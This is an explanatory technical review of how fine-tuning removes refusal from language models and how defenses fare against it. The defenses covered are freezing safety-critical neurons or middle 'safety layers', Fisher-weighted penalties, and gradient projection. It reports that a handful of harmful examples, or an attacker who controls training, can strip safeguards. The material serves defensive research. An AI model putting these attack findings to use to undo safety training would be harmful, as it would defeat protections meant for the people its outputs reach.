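# Defenses that protect located safety mechanisms from fine-tuning, and how they have held up

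## Why fine-tuning removes refusal, and what a defender can control

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A model trained to refuse such requests and follow instructions is called an aligned model, and the model before that training is called the base model. Companies often train aligned models further on their own data, for example to answer insurance questions or write in a house style. This further training, called fine-tuning, can weaken or remove refusal, whether or not anyone intends it.

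Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses against this loss, according to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Many start from the claim that refusal depends on a few weights, layers or directions inside the model, so a defender might protect that part and leave the rest free to learn. Whether this can work depends on why refusal is fragile and on who runs the training.

### Training refusal in, and training it out

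A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, which are numbers arranged in large matrices, determine how probable each possible next token is. To teach refusal, developers collect unsafe prompts, pair each with a refusal or a safe alternative answer, and adjust the weights until those answers become probable. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes this as a common defense that blocks over 95% of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks. The training also causes false refusal, in which the model turns down harmless requests. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model using people's preferences between answers.

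Fine-tuning uses the same machinery. Each example holds a user message u and a target answer a, and the training looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes the target answers more probable. In the formula that Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, give, simplified here by leaving out the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the training minimizes

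−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ ; θ + Δθ)

No term in this sum preserves refusal. Training on refusals strengthens it, and training on compliant answers to harmful requests weakens it. Training on solutions to arithmetic problems may cause refusal to drift in either direction, because nothing constrains it.

For a single weight matrix, the change is the weight update ΔW, the matrix after fine-tuning minus the matrix before. Full fine-tuning lets every entry of ΔW vary. Many of the defenses deal with a cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA keeps the original matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update:

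ΔW = ABᵀ

A has one row for each output of the original matrix, B has one row for each input, and both have only r columns, where r is the rank. (Hu and colleagues write the same product as BA.) One of the two factors starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged until training updates that factor.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension and uses a rank of 8. A square matrix of that size has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

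An adapter remains separate until someone adds it to W₀, so a provider can inspect or alter it after training. The adapter is small and its low rank limits the update to a few directions, but the product ABᵀ can still change every entry of W₀, including any that refusal depends on.

### Ten harmful examples, or none

Qi and colleagues tested two 2023 models, Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. In separate runs, they used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after training, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions that did not overlap with the harmful training examples. The instructions covered 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies.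 GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share rated 5, the most harmful.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary data) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
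| Dolly (ordinary data) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The ten-example run cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five training steps on Llama-2, whereas the safety training had used thousands or millions of examples. The test instructions were new to the models, so the ten examples had changed how the models treated harmful requests in general. Fine-tuning on the ordinary data weakened safety less, and it did so more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

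Both of those models are now old, but the result for harmful data has held up. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) weakened refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ten synthetic harmful examples. In their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) added 250 harmful pairs to a training set of 5,000 examples. Afterwards, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed to refuse 96% of harmful queries and Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to refuse 94%. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open models in nine ways and found none that withstood all nine.

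Results for ordinary data are now mixed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that one pass over Dolly substantially raised the harmfulness of three models, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a smaller rise in pruned versions of the same models. Li and colleagues found no comparable loss of safety after one pass over 5,000 Alpaca examples. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmful queries fell from 100% to 99%, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's rose from 82% to 95%. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five ordinary datasets. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first pass or two and then rarer again. The share of their safety questions that Qwen3-4B answered harmfully fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after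 training on school mathematics.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples reliably removes refusal. Ordinary data can also weaken it, but the effect varies in size, and even direction, with the model, the dataset and the length of training. Preserving refusal during ordinary fine-tuning is therefore little evidence that a defense works if the same model would have kept its refusal without it.

### Why so little training is enough

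Researchers have offered several explanations, and most defenses follow from one of them.

The narrowest explanation is that refusal is located in a small number of weights, which fine-tuning overwrites. When researchers delete weights or units to see what each one affects, some deletions damage refusal much more than general ability. The deleted parts are then called safety-critical neurons. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Yi and colleagues concluded that harmful fine-tuning does its damage mainly by disrupting the activity of these neurons. The matching defense is to freeze them, penalize changes to them, or restore their old values after fine-tuning.

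Some researchers locate the safety mechanism more coarsely, in whole layers. A model processes text in a sequence of layers, and they report that harmful and ordinary requests first become distinguishable in a contiguous band in the middle, called the safety layers. The defense is to freeze that band and train the other layers.

A different line of work looks for directions. At each layer a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in this space mediates refusal: removing it switched refusal off, and adding it made models refuse harmless instructions. Asif and Amiri work with a slightly richer object, a cone, meaning all the combinations of a few basis directions with non-negative coefficients. They took the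 cone from the aligned model and followed what happened to it during training on ten harmful examples. Harmful prompts activated the refusal directions less and less. A cone fitted afresh to the changing model rotated away from the original one. They also measured interference, the fraction of the training-induced movement Δh that falls inside the refusal directions,

‖B₀B₀ᵀΔh‖ / ‖Δh‖

where the columns of B₀ are the basis directions. This rose sharply, and the attack success rate rose along with it. That the curves move together does not settle which drives which, though the experiments of Arditi and colleagues, which intervened on the direction itself, make a causal role more plausible. Defenses of this type project the weight update out of the safety subspace, or penalize movement within it.

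The fourth explanation, "shallow alignment", is that safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of a response. A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a response that opens with refusal or agreement tends to continue that way. If this is right, fine-tuning can remove refusal by changing only those first tokens, and a defender would constrain fine-tuning most strongly there.

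Finally, the safety training may have left the harmful knowledge in place. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Jain and colleagues describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around existing capabilities, one that later training can strip off. If that is right, the defender should target the knowledge rather than protect the wrapper. That means making the knowledge unusable, by erasing it or scrambling the model's internal representation of it, or at least making it hard to recover.

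These accounts are compatible. A few neurons in the middle layers could produce a direction that determines the first tokens of an answer, while the knowledge is stored elsewhere and remains unchanged.

If deleting a set of weights makes refusal collapse, the current model needs those weights to refuse. But freezing them protects refusal only if no change to the *other* weights can produce compliance, which is a much stronger claim that the deletion experiment does not test. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that claim. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on an ordinary task and scored its safety under four kinds of harmful prompting, with lower scores being safer. The score was 53.8 after unrestricted fine-tuning, 34.0 with the 10% of parameters most relevant to safety frozen,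 and still 18.4 with half of all parameters frozen. They conclude that safety information is spread over many directions and that fine-tuning overwrites whatever part the freeze misses.

Freezing half a model also limits what it can learn in general, so some of the drop from 53.8 to 18.4 may come from weaker training. That part of the drop would also have appeared if the researchers had frozen the same number of weights at random. Without this comparison, called a matched control, it is hard to credit a defense's success to its theory of where safety is located in the model.

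### Who runs the training

Kim and colleagues write the defender's goal as a constrained problem: minimize the loss on the customer's task, subject to

L(W₀ + ΔW; D_safe) ≤ L(W₀; D_safe) + ε

Here L is the loss, D_safe is a set of harmful prompts with safe answers, and ε is the increase in safety loss the defender will tolerate. The formula does not specify who enforces the constraint.

In a fine-tuning service, the provider controls the training. The customer uploads data, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can use the result but never holds the weights. In Qi and colleagues' experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only training setting the customer could change was the number of passes over the data. The provider can screen the data, add its own safety examples, freeze layers, project the finished adapter, or test the model and decline to deploy it. When Qi and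 colleagues added 100 safety examples to their 100 harmful ones, the share of answers given the worst score fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. This was a large improvement, but the share was still far above the original model's 1.8%. Without such measures, a closed model is less protected than it may appear. Stanford HAI (2024) warned that fine-tuning interfaces bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

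After an open-weight release, whoever downloads the weights chooses the data, the step size, the number of steps and which layers to train, and can ignore every recommended safeguard, including freezing part of the model. Hossain and colleagues sort defenses by whether they act during the original alignment, during fine-tuning, or after it, and point out that the second and third kinds assume central control over fine-tuning. Only the first kind can protect open weights against a hostile user, because its protection is already in the weights. Researchers call this property tamper resistance.

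Open models also have honest users. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model may willingly freeze some layers if this preserves refusal, and a voluntary safeguard against accidents is useful to it. Preventing accidents is a much weaker claim than resisting attack, and papers on the subject do not always distinguish the two. Freezing neurons or layers, projecting updates and restraining the first tokens are all rules about how to train, so they suit a fine-tuning service or a cooperative user. For open models whose users may not cooperate, the remaining options are to remove harmful knowledge or harden the weights against simulated attacks before release.

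### What the numbers measure

Later results rest on four kinds of measurement, and papers use the same names for different things.

The *explicit refusal rate* is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines in recognizable words. The simplest way to measure it is to search the model's responses for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that the attacked model fulfills. Some researchers use a classifier or another language model to judge whether a request was fulfilled. Others, including Li and colleagues in their refusal experiments, define the rate as one minus the refusal rate, so any answer without a refusal phrase counts as a successful attack.

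A *harmfulness score* grades the content of the answer. Qi and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5. Hossain and colleagues report StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for how compliant, specific and convincing the answer is. Other papers use "harmful score" to mean the percentage of outputs that are harmful, so a 0.8 in one paper and an 80% in another may measure very different things.

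*Capability benchmarks* test what the model can still do. MMLU-Pro covers general knowledge and reasoning, and GSM8K covers school mathematics problems. An attack is less worrying if the model stops refusing but can no longer give useful help, so Hossain and colleagues count only attacks that lower a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10%.

Refusal and harmlessness are different properties, and they often diverge. A model can answer a dangerous question harmlessly by explaining the risks and pointing to help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models generally complied with harmful requests more often than they gave harmful answers. In the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the two rates often moved in opposite directions during training.

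A second cause is how refusals are counted. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses a language model as judge because phrase matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on each model's style. Fine-tuning changes style, so a model that still refuses, but in new words, can appear to have stopped refusing.

Meaningless answers can also be counted as unsafe. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions, it tended to answer safety questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, marked many of these letters as unsafe. A phrase matcher would make the same mistake, since a lone "C" contains no apology. The score therefore showed a loss of safety when the model had lost its ability to write an answer.

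Measured safety also depends on the choice of test questions. In the same experiments, after mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. A difference of a few points between two defenses on one benchmark with one judge is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

### Attackers who know the defense

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it targets. The idea became standard in research on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Attackers find such changes by following the gradient, which indicates how each pixel affects the output. In the 2010s many researchers published defenses that stopped the known attacks. A number of these had only made the gradient useless to attackers, and the classifier was still as easy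 to fool by other methods. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defenses and found that seven depended on this effect. Using attacks tailored to each of the seven, they broke six completely and one partially. Researchers concluded that a defense's success against existing attacks is weak evidence that it works, and that defenders should try to break their own defenses before publishing them.

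A researcher who tests a fine-tuning defense with one dataset, one step size and a few hundred steps has tested only one attacker, and a real attacker can change any of these. Some of the changes take no ingenuity. For each pairing of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different training settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within their capability limit. An attacker can also increase the attack budget, meaning the examples, steps and computation they are willing to use. According to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers proposing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training steps, while outside teams report that the best defenses resist only several hundred.

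How much an attacker can adapt depends on who runs the training. A customer of a fine-tuning service controls little besides the data, so a projection that the provider applies after training has to work even if the customer chose the examples to defeat it. Someone who downloads the model can change anything about the training, so a defense has to hold against procedures that its designers never tried.

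## Freezing or penalizing safety-critical neurons

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tested whether freezing safety-critical neurons preserves refusal in Llama-2 chat models. Deleting the weights they identified as safety-critical destroyed refusal, but freezing weights chosen by the same kind of score did little to preserve it. A softer defense, which penalizes changes to important weights instead of preventing them, has had mixed results on ordinary data.

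### Finding weights that matter only for safety

Wei and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single entry of a weight matrix. They separately scored each entry's importance for safety and for utility, their word for general ability. Their safety data paired harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection, with refusals written by Llama-2-7B-chat. Their utility data came from Alpaca, after they filtered out examples that touched on safety. Each score used 128 prompt-response pairs.

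Their main score, called SNIP, comes from research on pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller. For the entry in row i and column j of a matrix W, it is

I(Wᵢⱼ) = average over examples x of | Wᵢⱼ · ∂L(x)/∂Wᵢⱼ |

L(x) is the negative log probability of the response given the prompt. The derivative is how fast this loss changes as the weight changes, so multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.02 with a derivative of 5 scores 0.1. They also tried a score called Wanda, which multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its inputs and needs no derivative.

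A high safety score is not enough to isolate safety-critical weights, because the model also needs many of the high-scoring weights to write sentences. When Wei and colleagues deleted only the weights with the highest safety scores, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. That is no better than random guessing, which would score close to 0.38 because three of the tests offer two possible answers and three offer about four.

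They therefore subtracted one set from the other. Within each row of a matrix, they took the top q% of weights by safety score and dropped any that were also in the top p% by utility score:

S(p, q) = Sˢ(q) − Sᵘ(p)

With p and q both at 5, excluding the top utility weights from the top safety weights left 2.41% of the model's weights, so about half of the top safety weights were also top utility weights. When Wei and colleagues set these remaining weights to zero, the 7B model's attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from 0 to 92%, and its accuracy fell to 0.51. They call the effect on utility mild, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy above the guessing level.

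Smaller deletions did less damage to general ability but still exposed the model to attack. Deleting 0.53% of the weights in Llama-2-13B-chat let through only 13% of plain harmful requests. But it raised the success rate of adversarial suffixes (strings of text optimized to defeat refusal) from nearly zero to 84%.

The subtraction also did better than a common way of locating behavior, training a simple classifier on a model's internal activity. For about half of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But deleting the heads where it was most accurate damaged refusal less than deleting the weights in S(p, q) did, for the same loss of general accuracy, so a component's activity can indicate that a request is harmful even if refusal doesn't depend on that component.

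### Freezing the weights

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on n examples from Alpaca while freezing the q% of weights with the highest safety scores. They then gave the model 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Share of weights frozen | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
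| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

They conclude that freezing counters the attack only with ten examples and more than half of the weights frozen. Even then, the model complied with 23% of the harmful requests, and with 50 examples and the same weights frozen, it complied with 85%.

The uneven percentages in the first column match q = 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70 if we exclude the token embeddings and output layer, which hold about 4% of this model's weights. The frozen sets are therefore far larger than the 2.41% of weights whose deletion was enough to destroy refusal. If Wei and colleagues ranked the weights by the same scores in both experiments, the smallest frozen set also contains that 2.41%, since the top 5% by safety score lies inside the top 10%. In that case, all of those weights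 kept their exact values during fine-tuning, yet ten ordinary examples still removed refusal about as well as they did without freezing, at 52% against 53%.

The absolute numbers warrant some caution, because training on Alpaca appeared to do much less damage to the same model in Qi and colleagues' tests, and phrase matching can overstate the loss of refusal. Comparisons within a column are more reliable because every row uses the same measurement.

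The table also has no matched control, so freezing randomly chosen weights might have produced the same fall from 53% to 23%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, which is ordinary data, is a milder test than fine-tuning on harmful examples.

### New routes or missed weights

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning builds alternative pathways around the frozen weights. They base this on work by Lee and colleagues, who found that preference training made GPT-2 less toxic by bypassing the parts of the model that produce toxic text, while leaving those parts in place. Fine-tuning might bypass refusal in the same way. But this is only an analogy, since GPT-2 is much smaller than Llama-2 and its training reduced harmful output, whereas fine-tuning that bypasses refusal would increase it. Wei and colleagues did not trace any such pathway in Llama-2.

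The scores may also have missed weights that refusal depended on all along. SNIP scores each weight separately, so a backup weight that matters only when another fails can score low. SNIP also estimates the effect of deleting a weight, whereas fine-tuning moves it to a new value. Because the formula multiplies by the weight itself, a weight at zero always scores zero, however sensitive the loss is to changing it.

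Fine-tuning could open a new route to compliance even if a defender freezes every weight that produces refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever w₁ + w₂ is positive, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0. Deleting w₂ changes nothing, so the defender correctly concludes that only w₁ produces refusal and freezes it. If training then moves w₂ to −3, the sum becomes −1 and the model complies.

Another of Wei and colleagues' experiments suggests that this happens in practice. They deleted the weights ranked least important for safety, and the model still refused nearly all plain harmful requests with up to 55% of its weights gone. In the last row of the freezing table, the weights left free to train came almost entirely from the bottom 30% of the safety ranking, yet training them on 50 examples raised the attack success rate to 85%. If the two experiments ranked weights similarly, the model could refuse without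 those weights, so safety weights that the freeze missed are a poor explanation for the result.

Better identification seems to help when the frozen set is small. Kim and colleagues, whose freezing results on a safety-trained Llama-2-7B appeared earlier, also tried freezing patterns of weights instead of individual weights. They computed the main directions of the model's activations on harmful prompts with safe refusals and rewrote each weight matrix in terms of these directions, so that each coefficient represents a pattern spread across many weights. Freezing the most safety-relevant 10% of these coefficients gave a harmfulness score of 14.7 after fine-tuning, compared with 34.0 for freezing 10% of the original weights and 18.4 for freezing half of them. Part of the gain could come from slower learning, since directions that are prominent on safety examples may also be prominent on ordinary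 text.

An experiment could separate the two explanations more directly. A researcher would freeze a model's safety weights, fine-tune the rest until the model complied with harmful prompts, and then restore the changed weights to their original values one group at a time to see which groups bring refusal back. Deleting those groups from the original model would show whether refusal depended on them. If it did, the scores failed to identify them, and a better score could fix the defense. If it did not, training built a new route to compliance, and freezing the weights that the original model uses to refuse could not have prevented it. The researcher could also track the refusal direction. If harmful prompts still activate it strongly in the model that now complies, something later in the model is overriding it.

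Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, note that freezing "discrete" neurons did not prevent the loss of safety, and propose freezing a contiguous band of middle layers instead. No weights inside the band can then be trained, unlike those around individually frozen neurons. But training can still change the layers before and after the band, so freezing it does not by itself rule out training that bypasses the frozen layers.

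### Charging for movement

A freeze treats every weight as either untouchable or free. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 to stop networks from forgetting old tasks, grades the protection instead. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i in the aligned model, θᵢ is its current value, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which one can estimate by averaging the squared derivative of the log probability over safety examples:

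Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

Unlike SNIP, this formula does not multiply by the weight's own value, so a weight at zero can receive strong protection. In the example above, w₁ and w₂ would have the same Fisher information, because moving either one has the same effect on refusal.

*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) summarizes the statistical justification for the penalty. Researchers treat the earlier training as a prior belief about the weights and approximate that belief near θ* with a bell curve, whose negative logarithm is ½(θ − θ*)ᵀF(θ − θ*), up to a constant. The full matrix F has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Researchers often keep only the diagonal, which ignores the extra damage that two weights can do by moving together.

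Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, derive the same expression by analyzing safety performance. Assuming that the aligned model is already optimal on safety examples, they show that a small change Δθ reduces safety performance by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. They also argue that protection can fail because fine-tuning may start out avoiding the sensitive directions and then curve into them. Under their conditions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this lower bound by 16. Unlike a check on the initial direction, a penalty at least continues to oppose changes as the weights drift.

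But it pushes back with limited force. Take two weights, with F₁ = 10 for one that refusal depends on and F₂ = 0.1 for one that it hardly uses. Suppose the new training data pull each weight toward a position one unit away, with strength s. If d is the distance a weight moves, its share of the total loss is

(s/2)(d − 1)² + (λ/2) F d²

Setting the derivative to zero gives d = s / (s + λF). The table shows where the two weights settle.

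| Penalty λ | Training signal s | Safety weight moves | Other weight moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

When the signal is weak and λ = 1, the penalty works as intended, and the safety weight barely moves while the other weight learns. If refusal fails once the safety weight has moved by 0.5, any signal stronger than 10 will break it at λ = 1. The defender can raise λ to 100 to withstand a signal of 100, but the model then learns almost nothing from customer data that give a signal of 1. A strong enough signal can outweigh any finite λ. A short test can miss this failure because training may stop before the weights reach their final positions.

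*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) points out that an attacker who holds the weights can change the training loss. Here, the attacker can set λ to zero and so does not need a stronger signal.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, applied the same penalty to safety. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half harmful prompts with refusals and half harmless prompts that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on three ordinary tasks and used Llama Guard to judge its answers to three sets of harmful questions.

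| Task | Attack success, no penalty | Attack success, penalty | Task score, no penalty | Task score, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.0% | 44.8% | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Movie-review sentiment | 6.2% | 1.6% | 95.4 | 92.2 |
| Python code | 46.4% | 8.7% | 20.7 | 8.5 |

The penalty was too weak to protect refusal on mathematics, while on code it was strong enough to cut the model's score to less than half of what it was without the penalty. One would expect this kind of trade-off from the worked example. A method that mixed stored safety examples into the training, and penalized changes in the model's outputs on them, kept attack success at or below 0.7% on all three tasks, with a code score of 18.9. Preserving the model's behavior on harmful prompts therefore worked better than preserving its weights.

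Alssum and colleagues did not test the weight penalty with harmful data, but they did test a related penalty on changes in the model's final internal representation of the customer's own examples. This penalty also has a finite strength. On mathematics data, attack success was 2.7% when 10% of the examples were harmful and 55.6% when 20% were. The 2.7% may be unreliable, since they report identical attack success rates for clean and 10% harmful data on all three tasks. Even so, the penalty seems to have worked until the harmful training signal became too strong.

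More recent methods combine Fisher information with other tools. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) applies a Fisher-weighted penalty only to the part of a LoRA update that it classes as critical for alignment. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) mostly replaces the penalty with a form of subspace projection. It computes the Fisher information of the adapter's parameters on 500 safety examples and extracts the directions that account for 90% of it, about eight per layer. During training, it removes most of the gradient along those directions. It also penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities on safety examples. After each task, it tests refusal and retrains the model briefly on safety data if refusal has dropped by more than 5%.

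Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and programming data in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. Their safety score is the average of refusal, truthfulness and freedom from measured bias, so only a third of it reflects refusal. The score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary LoRA, 52.1 with elastic weight consolidation and 85.2 with SafeAnchor. Average scores on the three tasks were 62.7, 59.4 and 61.4 respectively. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the safety score fell from 88.7 to 39.2, 48.8 and 82.6 with the same three methods. The comparison may be unfair to elastic weight consolidation, because they recomputed its Fisher information for each domain and treat it as a method for protecting earlier tasks, not safety in particular.

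SafeAnchor also reports results as its components are added one at a time. Strict projection alone raised the Llama safety score from 43.6 to 79.6 but lowered the task score by 4.4 points. Relaxing the projection in layers that matter less for safety raised the safety score to 82.4 and recovered 2.5 of those points. The output penalty then added only 1.3 points of safety, and the monitoring added 1.5. The gain from projection probably doesn't come from slower learning in general, because a rank-16 adapter for one of this model's attention matrices has 131,072 parameters, and removing eight random directions would hardly restrict it. The choice of directions seems to matter, at least for ordinary data.

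The starting score of 91.4 is harder to accept at face value. Even with perfect refusal and no measured bias, that average requires a truthfulness score of at least 74, which would be surprisingly high for a 7B model from 2023. Guo and colleagues also tested the finished models with adversarial suffixes, which change the prompt rather than the weights. Models trained with SafeAnchor refused 78.4% of harmful requests, compared with 31.2% for ordinary LoRA. All the fine-tuning data were ordinary, including in an extension to finance and science. The results are therefore evidence that SafeAnchor reduces accidental loss of safety, but they do not show how well it would work if a customer uploaded harmful examples.

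## Freezing the safety layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues froze five to nine middle layers in each of four models, and the models kept most of their refusal behavior after fine-tuning on data with no harmful content. In October 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues retested the idea with harmful data in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples removed refusal whether they froze the published layers or a larger block they had located by a different method. Freezing did help when the training data contained only a few harmful examples.

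### Locating the band

Li and colleagues put every request in the same template, so the last token was always the same. Its vector was therefore identical for harmful and ordinary requests when it entered the first layer. Each layer modifies the vector, and the model uses the final vector to predict the first token of its answer. Somewhere in the layers, the vectors for requests that the model refuses must separate from those for requests that it answers.

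To find out where, they recorded the vector after each layer for 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests. Two ordinary requests on different subjects also produce different vectors, so they used pairs of ordinary requests as a baseline. For layer k they computed

gap(k) = average of [ ∠(nᵏ, mᵏ) − ∠(nᵏ, n′ᵏ) ]

where nᵏ and n′ᵏ are the vectors of two ordinary requests, mᵏ is the vector of a harmful one, and ∠ is the angle between two vectors. If ordinary pairs were 30 degrees apart at some layer and mixed pairs 45 degrees, the gap would be 15 degrees. In all four models the gap was almost zero in the first layers, widened quickly in the middle and then leveled off. The layers where it widened gave a first estimate of the safety layers. Three of the models had published base versions, and these showed no noticeable gap at any layer. Li and colleagues concluded that safety training creates the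 safety layers.

Li and colleagues then refined the boundaries by multiplying the weights in a candidate band by a constant close to 1. A constant above 1 strengthens the band's contribution to the output. Multiplying the weights in layers 7–12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2 cut the number of harmful requests it was inclined to answer from 29 to 9, but the count was the same for layers 6–12. False refusals were more sensitive to the choice of band, so they collected 721 harmless questions containing alarming verbs, such as "How to kill time?", and counted how many the model refused. They moved the upper boundary one layer at a time, kept the position that produced the most false refusals, and then did the same for the lower boundary.

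They reasoned that strengthening an additional safety layer should raise the number of false refusals, while strengthening an unrelated layer should lower it. The Llama-3 results do not fit this rule neatly. Strengthening layers 8–12 produced 334 false refusals, adding layer 7 reduced the number to 283, and adding layer 6 raised it to 371. By the rule, layer 7 is not a safety layer, but the final band, layers 6–12, includes it.

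Other researchers have also found that layers interact. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from aligned models into their base versions. Among the feed-forward layers, layers 8–11 had the strongest effect on refusal, but adding more aligned blocks sometimes reduced refusal. *SLDR* (2026) separates layers that increase refusal when strengthened from layers that decrease it, and uses both to repair models after fine-tuning. The middle layers clearly matter for refusal in these models, but exactly where they begin and end is less certain.

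### Training everything else

Li and colleagues' defense, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), freezes the safety layers and trains all the other layers as usual. Layers below the safety layers still learn, because the training signal passes back through the frozen layers.

The main tests used two datasets, both based on a collection of financial and general conversations. One had 1,000 ordinary examples. The other had 3,000, half of them with answers that began "Sure, the answer is:". Li and colleagues call the second a backdoor dataset because it trains the model to start by agreeing but contains no harmful requests. In the table, the harmful rate is the share of AdvBench requests that the model did not refuse. Layer numbers start at 0. Gemma has 18 layers and the other models have 32.

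| Model | Safety layers | Before training | Ordinary data, full | Ordinary data, SPPFT | "Sure" data, full | "Sure" data, SPPFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 5.77% | 44.42% | 9.62% | 42.69% | 6.15% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 1.35% | 10.58% | 2.88% | 58.85% | 6.73% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 3.27% | 18.27% | 5.58% | 54.04% | 6.35% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 11–15 | 0.77% | 40.00% | 7.12% | 87.69% | 3.27% |

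On average, the harmful rate rose by 3.51 percentage points on ordinary data with SPPFT and by 25.53 points with full fine-tuning. On the "Sure" data, it rose by 2.84 points with SPPFT and by 58.03 points with full fine-tuning. The two methods scored about the same on the training task and on a general knowledge test.

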